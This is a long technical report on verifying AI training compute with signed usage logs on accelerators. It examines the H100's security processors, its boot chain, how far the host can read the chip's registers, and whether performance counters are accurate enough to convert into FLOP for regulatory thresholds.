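# From Performance Counter to Signed Log Entry: Securing Usage Records on AI Chips

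## What lies between a counter on an AI chip and a signed log entry?

A signed log entry is a record of how much work a computer chip did over some period, digitally signed with a secret key inside that chip. Researchers who study AI regulation have proposed using such entries as evidence of how much computation a developer used. The chips are accelerators, such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, which do the arithmetic for training and running large AI models. Developers link thousands of them for a single training run. Their work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

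Lawmakers already set thresholds in FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

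*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a developer with its own data centre could falsely report that 80% of its machines are answering users' queries and 20% are training a model, when the whole facility is working on one training run. The developer could also report one large training run as a series of unrelated runs. A cloud company might notice such deception by a customer, but rival governments may have no third party that both would allow to check.

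The chip itself could therefore keep the record. Shavit (2023) proposed an early design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, in which each chip would save, at random moments, a fingerprint of the model held in its memory. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprints with the developer's account of the training. The log would contain no operation counts, but it should still let inspectors establish total training compute, among other facts. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, noted in a working paper that NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips, and that these could be a starting point for governance. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip.

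O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give a clearer account of the counting version, which they call compute accounting. Meters on the chip track its activity, and the chip signs the result. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, argue that verifiable claims about chip behaviour would be most distinctively useful between states. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building and installing verification hardware.

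### Terms

A hash is a short number that a public formula computes from data of any size. Changing one digit of the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to turn a hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signer used that private key to sign exactly this data.

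Firmware is low-level code that runs on a device's own processors, beneath the operating system. Petrie and Aarne point out that it has an advantage over ordinary software because an owner can replace ordinary software at will, while a device with secure boot runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

Some component has to come first, with nothing underneath to check it. Engineers call it the root of trust, and they assume that it behaves correctly and derive their trust in the other components from it. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is much wider. It takes in all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the log to be true. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware it is running. It normally contains a hash of that firmware, taken before the firmware runs, which security engineers call a firmware measurement. (The phrase has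 nothing to do with counting operations.)

### The path of one entry

Take an invented entry for one hour of work by one chip:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Chip identifier | A7-0412 |
| Interval | 3 March, 14:00 to 15:00 UTC |
| Operation count | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Sequence number | 2,117 |
| Signature | a number computed from the four fields above with the chip's private key |

The count is what an H100 would produce at 40% of its peak rate, which Shavit assumes to be 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. About 6.9 million such entries, equivalent to 10,000 chips working for 29 days, would reach the EU's threshold. Each entry passes through six stages: event signal, counter register, read path, logging firmware, signature and export.

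The event signal is an electrical pulse that a circuit emits when it finishes a unit of work. On an AI chip, the circuits that matter most are the tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload studies in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations (FLOP) in large language models. One tensor-core instruction performs many operations, so a pulse may mark an instruction rather than a single FLOP. Someone then has to decide how many FLOP each kind of instruction counts as. This section assumes 4,096 FLOP per instruction.

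Each pulse adds one to a counter register, a small piece of hardware that stores a number. During the sample hour, the count rises by about 3.5 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, a single 32-bit register for the whole chip would fill up and restart from zero more than twenty times a second, while a 64-bit register would last about six years. On present chips, these registers are performance counters, which manufacturers include to help programmers find out why their code is slow.

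Software must read a counter's value from its register before using it, and the route the value takes is called the read path. Today that path usually ends in a monitoring program on the host computer, the ordinary server that controls the accelerators. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with NVIDIA's management library. The program takes one sample before a stretch of work and another after it, and the library uses the two to compute the activity in between. For the sample entry, the program takes these readings at 14:00 and 15:00.

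That arrangement suits an operator who wants accurate data about their own machines. A verifier (the regulator, government or inspector who relies on the log) needs the reading to reach a protected processor on the chip without passing through software that the owner controls. O'Gara and colleagues warn that securing each component separately is not enough, because the data must also be protected as it moves from the counters to the component that reports it.

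The logging firmware then subtracts the earlier reading from the later one, multiplies the difference by 4,096 to get 1.44 × 10¹⁸, and attaches the chip's identifier, the times and the next sequence number. The sequence number should come from what O'Gara and colleagues describe as a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. Several small processors inside NVIDIA's GPUs could in principle run this code. Whichever does, Shavit's design depends on the chipmaker signing only firmware that keeps the log, and on preventing anyone from reinstalling older signed versions that don't. Shavit mentions a precedent of sorts, NVIDIA's use of a firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

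The firmware sends the finished entry to the security processor, a small processor that handles secure boot and keys. The security processor hashes the four fields and signs the hash. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip generates its own key pair, and the verifier receives the public key before logging begins. If anyone later changes 1.44 to 1.43, the signature no longer matches the entry.

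Export sends the entry to the verifier, normally through the host. The owner cannot edit the entry in transit but can lose it, though a verifier who has entries 2,116 and 2,118 will notice that 2,117 is missing. Shavit proposes two ways to export records. The chip can keep its records until an inspector collects them, in memory that only the firmware can write to, which suits a data centre cut off from the internet. Or it can send each signed record to a server that the verifier trusts, and stop working until the server acknowledges receipt.

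The verifier still has to combine counts from individual chips into a total for each model, since an entry covers one chip for one hour and a legal threshold covers one training run. Petrie and Aarne propose that chips pass their counts along with the data they exchange, and they show how easily this can count the same work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip keeps only a running total, it adds 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000. Their design therefore stores the count of every contributing chip separately, which takes roughly 30 MB for a million chips, and attaches a signed certificate to data that leaves the cluster.

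### A valid signature on a false number

A signature is evidence of which chip signed a number, but not that the number is true. Suppose that the register in the example starts each hour at zero and that something clears it again at 14:45. At 15:00 the firmware reads only the last fifteen minutes of work. The log entry gives 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a quarter of the real figure, but its signature is valid. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about cryptographic modules in general. If the input is corrupt, nobody can trust the output, even when the module has processed it correctly. They also note that users can directly control and reset the performance counters on AI chips. They want governance to rely on "secure meters" that users can reset only on agreed occasions, such as the renewal of a licence.

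A verifier needs to trust that the private key never left chip A7-0412, and that the public key on file belongs to that chip, to believe that the chip signed the entry. Believing the number in the entry also requires trusting the event signal, the conversion into FLOP, the register, the read path and the firmware, that is, the whole TCB. Resetting a counter is only one way to introduce a false value.

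Attestation closes part of the gap by letting the verifier use a firmware measurement to check that the chip is running the agreed logging code. Under the DICE standard, for instance, each stage of start-up contributes a hash to this measurement. But the measurement covers only code, so it stays the same even if a wire fails to pulse or the host can write to a register.

### The owner as adversary

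Usage records must be protected from the chip's owner, whereas most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders. The owner controls the host computer, including its operating system and drivers, has physical access to the chip for years, and may be a government.

Shavit models this party as a "covert adversary", one that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. That seems right for a log, since a state that openly leaves a treaty has no reason to forge its records. For companies, Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars to pass tests they should have failed. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to cheating. It might also have helped design the verification hardware, which would have given it a chance to plant a weakness. Shavit also worries that a chipmaker and a chip owner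 might collude on firmware with a hidden way to turn off the logging.

Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in firmware and in the logic of the rules. Well-funded groups outside government could also physically attack selected individual chips. States have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious danger from states.

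Nobody in this literature expects the chip to withstand all of that alone. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine both attestation and the enforcement of signed firmware, and so relies on inspectors who check a random sample of chips for damage. To catch a large run, the sample needs to include only one of the chips it used. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP hidden among ten million chips worldwide, Shavit estimates that a 90% chance of detection within 30 days would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked a thousand chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. The estimate is for logs of model fingerprints, but the same reasoning applies to any log whose integrity depends on an intact chip. CNAS also thinks that chips that show lasting traces of tampering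 could be secure enough where occasional inspections are possible.

### What exists in 2026

The H100 already has several parts of this path. It has the counters, and Ansari, drawing on the RAND paper, describes its secure boot, signed attestation reports and keys fused in at manufacture. But the chip lacks a protected link between the counters and the keys. In February 2026 Monfared and colleagues reported that the H100 has no built-in capability for sealed logging and that a host with administrator's powers over the machine can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Outsiders cannot add the link because the firmware is closed and signed by the vendor. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode shields a customer's code and data from the machine's operator, but in Monfared and colleagues' assessment it gives no guarantee about the accounting of resources. They infer a GPU's activity from how quickly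 it solves puzzles it is given, which avoids the need for trusted counters. They present the results as indicators of use and do not claim proof.

In April 2026, Ansari judged that on-chip metering still "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. This is the third of four grades, which run from currently deployable to speculative. Ansari repeats an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take four more years to spread widely enough. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range by allowing one to four years to change the designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier work. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Oxford group's "few years", unless the first installations are enough for an agreement to begin. Repurposing the performance counters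 in existing chips would be the cheapest option. Ansari would accept it for domestic rules where the operators cooperate, but rates it the weakest option against an owner who means to cheat.

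## Which processor on an accelerator would read the counters and sign the result?

In the sample entry, one security processor held the chip's private key and signed what the logging firmware sent it. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs divide that work among several processors. A logger needs access to both the counters and a signing key, but a processor with access to one may not have access to the other.

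NVIDIA chips typically contain 10 to 40 small control cores that use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). Most have routine jobs such as managing power or running the video circuits. The three that matter for a usage log are the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2). The H100 has all three. It belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which came after Ampere and before Blackwell.

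NVIDIA publishes little about these processors. When a developer asked on the company's forum how SEC2 works, the reply in *About CE and SEC2* was that the name is internal and "we do not document these further". The fullest outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 MLSys paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University. To reconstruct how the H100's confidential computing mode works, they added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls made by the closed software, and checked their findings against NVIDIA's patents.

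### FSP, GSP and SEC2

The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the chip's internal root of trust. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a dedicated processor that starts as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host, from a boot ROM that nobody can patch after manufacture. The driver on the host can send the FSP messages through a queue to have it check and start other firmware, or to read or change the chip's settings, including whether confidential computing is on. The FSP needs only public keys to check firmware, and sources disagree on whether it also uses the chip's private keys.

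The GSP manages the chip's routine operation. NVIDIA's driver used to do this work on the host, but the GSP has done much of it by default since Turing, two generations before Hopper, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. The GSP's main program, the GSP Resource Manager (GSP-RM), takes high-level commands from the host and turns them into changes to individual control registers. Only NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, can send those commands.

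A logger would benefit from the GSP's broad access to the GPU. According to RISC-V International's summary of a talk by an NVIDIA vice president, the GSP "has full access to everything in the GPU", which should include the performance counters. NVIDIA's driver source code, in a copy hosted by the operating-system project DragonFly BSD, also suggests this. The resource manager's profiling interface has functions that reserve performance-monitor resources, stream their output and carry out operations on registers. However, the resource manager runs partly on the host and partly on the GSP, and the function names alone do not show which part does each job.

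In confidential mode, SEC2 decrypts incoming data, checks that nobody has altered signed commands, and wipes memory before the GPU passes to another customer. Unlike the GSP, it accepts commands from software outside the operating system's kernel as well as from kernel drivers. According to Gu and colleagues' reading of NVIDIA's patents, only SEC2 can access the device identity key, a private key unique to each chip that NVIDIA burns into fuses during manufacture.

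In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues count 44 other keys on the chip that protect traffic between the GPU and the host in confidential mode. Six belong to the GSP, six to SEC2 and 32 to the copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. None of these keys would suit a usage log, because the chip shares them with the customer's driver, and anyone who controlled the driver could forge entries indistinguishable from the chip's own. A verifier needs a signature from a private key that stays on the chip, which on an H100 means the device identity key or the attestation key that it certifies.

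### How the chip starts

A logger is only as trustworthy as the code that ran before it. The Linux page, Gu and colleagues' paper and a 2024 answer by an NVIDIA engineer, in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 ... the same thing?*, together give this sequence for Hopper:

1. Some boards carry an external root of trust, a separate security chip made by Microchip. It controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware, and it checks the FSP's firmware first. On boards without this chip, the sequence starts at step 2.
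2. The FSP's own boot ROM checks the same firmware, and the FSP starts.
3. The host driver puts the next firmware in ordinary system memory and sends the FSP its location, a hash, a public key and a signature. This firmware is the GSP's "first mutable code", the first code on that processor that NVIDIA can replace after manufacture. The FSP copies it, verifies the signature and starts it.
4. The first mutable code copies GSP-RM into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.
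5. The GSP starts SEC2.

The host supplies the GSP's firmware but cannot alter it without invalidating NVIDIA's signature. The engineer considers the external chip more fundamental than the FSP because it starts first and controls updates to the flash memory. Where the external chip is present, an attacker must defeat two checks to make the FSP run altered firmware.

Ampere had no such role for an FSP, and its host driver had more to coordinate. *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, another page of the Linux kernel documentation, describes firmware at different levels of privilege. "Heavy Secured" code can reach almost everything on the chip, and the hardware checks its signature. "Light Secured" code has fewer privileges, and Heavy Secured code normally has to load it. *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* explains that after a reset, a program called FWSEC, stored in a ROM on the card, verifies firmware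 and loads it onto several of the chip's small processors. SEC2's boot ROM then verifies a Heavy Secured loader called Booter, which runs on SEC2 and verifies GSP-RM. GSP-RM runs on the GSP with Light Secured privileges. Nothing is then left to load SEC2's own everyday software, so the GSP has to stop running GSP-RM, run a Heavy Secured program that loads the SEC2 software, and then return to GSP-RM.

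Hopper replaces most of this with a single message exchange between the driver and the FSP, so an inspector has fewer programs and handovers to examine, although GSP-RM is still at the end of the chain. The design may not stay that simple. According to the Linux page, which covers Hopper and Blackwell, SEC2 plays no part in starting the GSP. But Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that lets SEC2 start the GSP from Blackwell onwards, and they suspect NVIDIA is moving early security functions into SEC2. An agreement that named a particular processor as the logger could be out of date one chip generation later.

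### Which processor signs attestation reports?

The processor that signs attestation reports is the obvious candidate to sign log entries, but public sources disagree on which one it is. NVIDIA's patents name SEC2, while a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference named the FSP. The H100's certificates link the device identity to the GSP's boot ROM. The engineer on the forum also pointed to the GSP, and explained that one partition of its firmware composes the attestation messages and another signs them.

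The two accounts that point to the GSP seem the most reliable for Hopper. The engineer was answering a question about that generation, and the certificates come from working chips, whereas companies write patents to cover many possible designs. However, Gu and colleagues' 2026 slides list attestation among SEC2's functions.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the conflict between the FSP and SEC2 accounts makes no difference to users. That is reasonable for a customer who wants to know whether a GPU is genuine, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. The conflict matters more for a usage log. If only SEC2 can use the identity key, a logger on the GSP has to hand its entry to SEC2 for signing, and the firmware of both processors becomes part of the TCB. If the GSP signs, one processor could do both the counting and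 the signing, but the signing code would share that processor with the resource manager.

### How much of the chip the host can read

A logger must also prevent the host from accessing the registers that the logger relies on. The host's administrators can freely read and change the GPU's control registers when confidential computing is off. When it is on, a hardware filter is supposed to block access to most of them.

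Gu and colleagues tested the filter on an H100. The host reaches the control registers through a range of addresses called BAR0, which spans 16 MB on this chip. Their program imitated an attacker by reading the whole range in four-byte steps. It did this once in each mode, making about 4.2 million reads each time.

| Result of the read | Confidential computing off | Confidential computing on |
| --- | --- | --- |
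| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that the filter hides registers from the host, but the program only read registers, so the figures do not show which ones the host could still write to. A zero also does not prove that a register is hidden, because the address may be unused or the register may contain zero. Since NVIDIA does not publish what most registers do, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the remaining 1,042 would help someone falsify a log. Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain what those registers are for and why they need to stay readable.

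Switching on the filter is not enough to protect a usage log, because the same mode turns off the performance counters, which could otherwise reveal what a customer's program is doing.

### Five places for the logger

A logger could run on the host, on a controller elsewhere on the board, on the GSP, on a security processor, or in a new block of circuits built for it. The table describes these options on Hopper and Blackwell, except for the last row, which covers a design that does not yet exist on these chips.

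| Place | What joins the TCB | Access to counters | Access to a signing key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host driver or agent | The host's operating system, driver and monitoring software | Yes, with confidential computing off | Can request a signed firmware report, but not a signature on its own figures |
| Board controller | The controller's firmware, its administrators and its link to the GPU | Normally yes, but not in confidential mode | The external root of trust has a key, but the management controller that sees the counters is a different component |
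| GSP | GSP-RM and the firmware that starts it | Very probably | Probably on Hopper |
| FSP or SEC2 | Its firmware, and GSP-RM if that supplies or controls the counters | Unclear | Sources disagree |
| Separate block | Its circuits and firmware, and the component that signs for it | Yes, if designers wire it to the event signals | Yes, if designers give it a key or a protected link to one |

**Host driver or agent.** Today's monitoring products read the counters through software on the host. NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, for example, is a free service that shows owners how busy and how healthy their GPUs are. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture* page, the data passes from the GPU through the driver and NVIDIA's management library to Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a monitoring program, and then to an agent that exports it. All of this software runs on the owner's host. If DCGM fails, the agent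 continues with whatever checks it can still make. That suits maintenance, but a verifier would have to treat the interruption as a gap in the record.

Fleet Intelligence also uses a chip signature. According to NVIDIA, its agent collects hashes of the GPU's firmware, signed with the chip's own credentials, and sends them to an NVIDIA server for checking, either daily or on demand. NVIDIA mentions no such signature on the usage data, so a dashboard can show a genuine chip running approved firmware beside utilisation figures that the host has altered. The agent's code is open source, which lets customers see what it collects but does not prove that an owner is running the published version. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide limits attestation in this product to Blackwell and newer GPUs that are not in confidential mode, which excludes Hopper.

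In December 2025 NVIDIA presented the service as optional software that customers install themselves, and it was not meant to police its users. NVIDIA also stated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

Attesting the GPU does not protect against a dishonest driver. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported loading a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver and finding that the GPU still passed attestation. A reply explained that the GPU signs hashes of the firmware on its own processors, including firmware that the driver loads onto them, but NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the kernel driver. The developer concluded that the CPU would have to attest the driver instead. The CPU can do this if the driver runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment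 that the CPU protects from the rest of the host. But this would add the CPU and its maker's firmware to the TCB, and the GPU's counters would be off in a fully confidential setup.

**Board controller.** Servers usually have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians control the machine remotely, even when its main operating system is down. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists GPU performance counters among the information this controller can normally read. A logger there would be safe from a compromised operating system but not from the owner, whose technicians can log in to the controller and gain full access to the server. In confidential mode, the GPU gives the controller only basic information about the card's health.

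The external root of trust is better protected and already has a signing identity. NVIDIA's documentation for its networking devices (2026) describes certificates for these chips that lead back to an NVIDIA root certificate and that management software can retrieve. The engineer on the forum added that the chip can attest to itself and to the contents of the flash memory without involving the host. Neither source describes the chip as having access to the GPU's counters. To sign usage figures, it would need a protected connection to those counters that bypasses the management controller.

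The GSP is the most plausible choice for chips already in data centres, because it can very probably read the counters and may well have access to a signing key. Its weakness is the size and complexity of its firmware. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reported that the files for the Turing, Ampere and Ada generations came to 62 MB when developers added GSP firmware to Linux's public collection. No single chip uses all of that, but GSP-RM plainly does much more than read a few registers. NVIDIA also revises it with new driver versions, so a verifier who approved one version might have to examine closed code again a few months later, even if the logging part had not changed.

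The host also has some influence over the GSP. NVIDIA's driver documentation includes a setting that disables GSP firmware, so a logging scheme would have to remove that option or count any period without the firmware as missing. In confidential mode, Gu and colleagues found that the driver and GSP encrypt the contents of their commands but leave much of the information that manages the queue exposed. A malicious host might change this information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. A logger that read the counters only when a command arrived could therefore miss work, so it would be safer for the GSP to take readings on its own schedule and number them itself.

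Giving the logger its own partition could reduce the amount of trusted code. NVIDIA's RISC-V processors use a separation kernel, a small program that divides the software into isolated parts that engineers can verify separately. A fault in the resource manager (GSP-RM) should then not be able to alter the logger's code or memory. But software isolation would not protect the counters. GSP-RM would remain in the TCB unless the hardware prevented it from resetting the counters or choosing which events they count.

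**The FSP and SEC2** both have narrower duties than the GSP, which should make their firmware easier to examine. It is unclear whether either can read the counters. In Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, neither takes part in performance monitoring. On Ampere, though, Heavy Secured code running on SEC2 could reach nearly everything on the chip. Any restriction on newer chips could therefore lie in the firmware or access rules, and removing it might not require new wiring.

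If a security processor cannot read the counters directly, the GSP has to supply the readings, which keeps GSP-RM in the TCB. Direct access would take GSP-RM out of the TCB, but the processor that protects the chip's identity key would then have to run extra code to keep time, read counters and format records, and a flaw in that code could expose the key. Of the two security processors, SEC2 is more exposed to attack because it already accepts commands from software outside the kernel.

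**Separate block.** A new block could receive the event signals directly and keep its count in registers that the GSP and host cannot change. GSP-RM, the large resource manager, would then have no role in producing the count. This design is close to the secure meters that O'Gara and colleagues want, and it could be combined with the hardened security module that CNAS proposed. The block could sign entries with its own key or send them over a dedicated connection to a security processor. If a security processor signed them, the TCB would have to include its signing firmware but not GSP-RM.

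Adding another small processor would be fairly ordinary work for NVIDIA. RISC-V International describes NVIDIA's reusable Peregrine subsystem, which combines RISC-V cores with memory-transfer and security hardware and serves more than 30 control and management applications. It would be harder to bring signals from circuits all over the chip to one place and ensure that nothing else can alter the count. NVIDIA would also have to decide whether the processor should be a dedicated root of trust, perhaps based on an open design such as Caliptra or OpenTitan. A separate block can only protect chips made after its introduction, so for NVIDIA chips already in use, a logger on the GSP would be more realistic, with GSP-RM in the TCB.

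### Accelerators from other companies

AMD's Instinct accelerators, Google's TPUs and Chinese AI chips have their own internal processors, so a verifier would need to find out, for each design, which processor controls the counters and which can use a private key. Large firmware is not unique to NVIDIA. Phoronix put Linux's collection of firmware for AMD GPUs at 80 MB, although that covered more than a decade of products, from old graphics cards to Instinct accelerators. Gu and colleagues also point to research on confidential computing for other kinds of AI accelerator, where researchers can generally change the hardware more freely than they can with a commercial GPU.

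## Should usage be counted by existing performance monitors or by a purpose-built meter?

A logger signs whatever number it receives, so the choice of counter matters as much as the choice of processor. On NVIDIA's current chips, the number would come from a configurable performance monitor, a block of counters built for debugging and tuning. Software selects which events these counters record. The alternative is a fixed-function usage meter. Its circuit design determines which event it counts and how it behaves, so software cannot change either.

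### How a performance monitor works

A modern Intel CPU can count hundreds of kinds of event, but each core has only seven counters, according to a 2019 paper by Das, Werner and colleagues, *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*. Three count fixed events, such as completed instructions. Privileged software sets up each of the other four by writing the chosen event's code to a control register, resetting the counter to zero and setting a bit that enables it. The software can then read the counter at any time (polling), or have the processor interrupt the program each time a set number of events has occurred, and take a reading then (sampling).

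A counter adds up events from whatever is running on its core. To get a figure for one program, the operating system has to save the counts when it switches to another program and restore them when it switches back.

When a programmer wants to follow more events than there are slots, the software can rotate events through the slots and scale up each partial count, which is called multiplexing. Suppose the software counts matrix instructions for one second in every two and doubles the result. If the program does most of its matrix work during the uncounted seconds, the total will be far too low. Statistical methods such as *BayesPerf* (2021) can reduce errors in performance monitoring, but the result is still an estimate.

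GPUs follow the same pattern on a larger scale. An H100 spreads its arithmetic over more than a hundred streaming multiprocessors (SMs), near-identical units that each contain tensor cores and their own counters. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) traces how NVIDIA's profiling software uses these counters. The programmer requests a metric, such as a cache hit rate, and a closed NVIDIA library determines which hardware events it requires. The driver then writes a configuration to the GPU's monitoring system, which assigns an event to each counter. After the program runs, the monitoring system copies the counts into a buffer in the host's memory, where the library combines them.

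Wang and colleagues catalogued 2,785 countable events on the H100 and about 236,000 metrics that the library derives from them. They also found that a program can read eight counter registers on its own SM while it runs, and that whoever is doing the profiling can choose what those registers count. *ShadowScope* (2025) notes that the GPU cannot count some events together, which limits this choice.

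Each of these features helps a programmer and causes trouble for a usage log:

| Feature | Use to a programmer | Problem for a usage log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event selection | One counter serves many investigations | The same register may hold tensor instructions in one hour and cache misses in the next |
| Enable bit | Counting can begin at the slow part of a program | Work done while the counter is off leaves no trace |
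| Reset | Every test starts from zero | Earlier work disappears |
| Few slots | The monitor takes up little of the chip | A profiling session can displace the event that the log depends on |
| Multiplexing and sampling | The monitor covers more events and shows changes over time | The total may become an estimate |
| Save and restore | One program's events stay separate from another's | Software holds the running total and can lose it |
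| Copying to host memory | Analysis tools can run on the host | The reading passes through memory that the owner controls |

A cooperative operator could avoid most of this by setting one configuration and leaving it alone. But a verifier would need evidence that the configuration had not changed during the hour. The logging firmware would therefore have to record the control registers as well as the counts, and any component able to write to those registers would become part of the TCB.

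### How accurate the counts are

Performance counters can also be wrong when nobody interferes with them. Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2021), in *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations*, extended a 2013 investigation of this problem. They wrote a test program that executes more than 200 million instructions, worked out the correct totals from the code, and ran it ten times on each of a range of Intel and AMD processors. *Validation of hardware events for successful performance pattern identification* (2017) found little other research of this kind and called theirs the most extensive.

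Weaver and colleagues found errors in the counts of most events they tested on Intel and AMD processors. Each hardware interrupt, such as one from the operating system's regular timer, usually added an extra event, so identical runs gave different totals. Some processors counted certain instructions more than once. Only a few events were exact, among them conditional branches on several Intel chips. *HPCCFA* (2026), a proposal to use counters to check which path a program took, assumes that the same code will always complete the same number of instructions. Weaver and colleagues' results contradict this for Intel and AMD processors, although they found more consistent counts on ARM, POWER and SPARC machines.

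The floating-point results are the most relevant to a compute log. For one class of vector arithmetic, an Intel Core2 counted exactly 23.2 million in every run of the test program. An Intel Atom averaged 88.3 million and varied between runs by about 70,000, or less than 0.1%, which would hardly matter in an hourly total. Three AMD processors counted 15.8 million. The difference between processors was more than fivefold, partly because the manufacturers' events do not count quite the same thing. Intel's Haswell generation had no event for this kind of work. A treaty that specified "the floating-point counter" could therefore refer to different quantities on different chips, and some chips might have no such counter.

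Das and colleagues looked at how other researchers had handled such errors. Of 41 security papers that used performance counters, only four acknowledged that the counts vary between runs, and none tried to correct for it. In fields such as performance analysis and high-performance computing, where researchers know the counters better, more than 45% of the papers advised against relying on them. A variation of 1–5% can spoil a malware detector, which looks for small differences between programs, but a usage log would tolerate it more easily. Das and colleagues also showed that an adversary can manipulate the counters to get past some defences, which is a problem for a usage log too.

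Recent evidence from GPUs is more encouraging. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, an NVIDIA study by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), compared the GPU's own count of tensor operations with the number predicted by a formula. For NVIDIA's main family of matrix-multiplication programs, the two agreed to within 1,000 FLOP in every test. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the count was almost perfect. The case against using these counters in an adversarial setting therefore depends much more on who controls them than on their accuracy.

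Pedersen and colleagues also tried a lower-overhead method that can run continuously on thousands of GPUs. They multiplied the fraction of time that the tensor cores were busy by the chip's clock speed relative to its maximum, which gives the percentage of peak performance. They compared the results with the developers' own figures for 608 training jobs on H100s. The averages were nearly the same, at 25.0% from the counters and 25.1% from the developers, but the two figures for any one job differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

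Some of the largest differences came from mistakes in the developers' software. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54.27% of peak, while the counters gave 25.58%. The software's calculation used four times the true width for part of the model, which roughly tripled the reported FLOP. The corrected figure was 18.45%, which still did not match the counters closely. Even so, the case shows that counters could improve on self-reported compute even if every developer were honest.

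A GPU meter also has to cover every SM. Wang and colleagues ran a job of 114 pieces on 64 SMs of an H100, so 50 SMs received two pieces each and 14 received one. The SMs with two pieces stayed busy 1.8 times as long as those with one. If the pieces were equal, a monitor that read one of the 14 SMs and multiplied by 64 would miss 44% of the work.

### Turning counts into FLOP

Converting instruction counts to operation counts is simple for ordinary arithmetic. *Pagoda* (2025) counts each addition or multiplication instruction as one operation and each fused multiply-add as two, since it does both.

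Tensor instructions do many more floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix produces M × N results, each of which takes K multiplications and about K additions, for a total of 2MNK FLOP. The standard instruction on Ampere GPUs handles tiles with M = 16, N = 8 and K = 16, so it does 4,096 FLOP, the figure assumed for the sample entry. Volta's instruction used a 16 × 16 × 16 tile and did 8,192. Hopper added instructions with larger tiles. *Pagoda* multiplies its tensor counts by 2,048 on an Ampere graphics card, which could be right for a smaller tile, but using that factor for the 4,096-FLOP instruction would halve the logged total.

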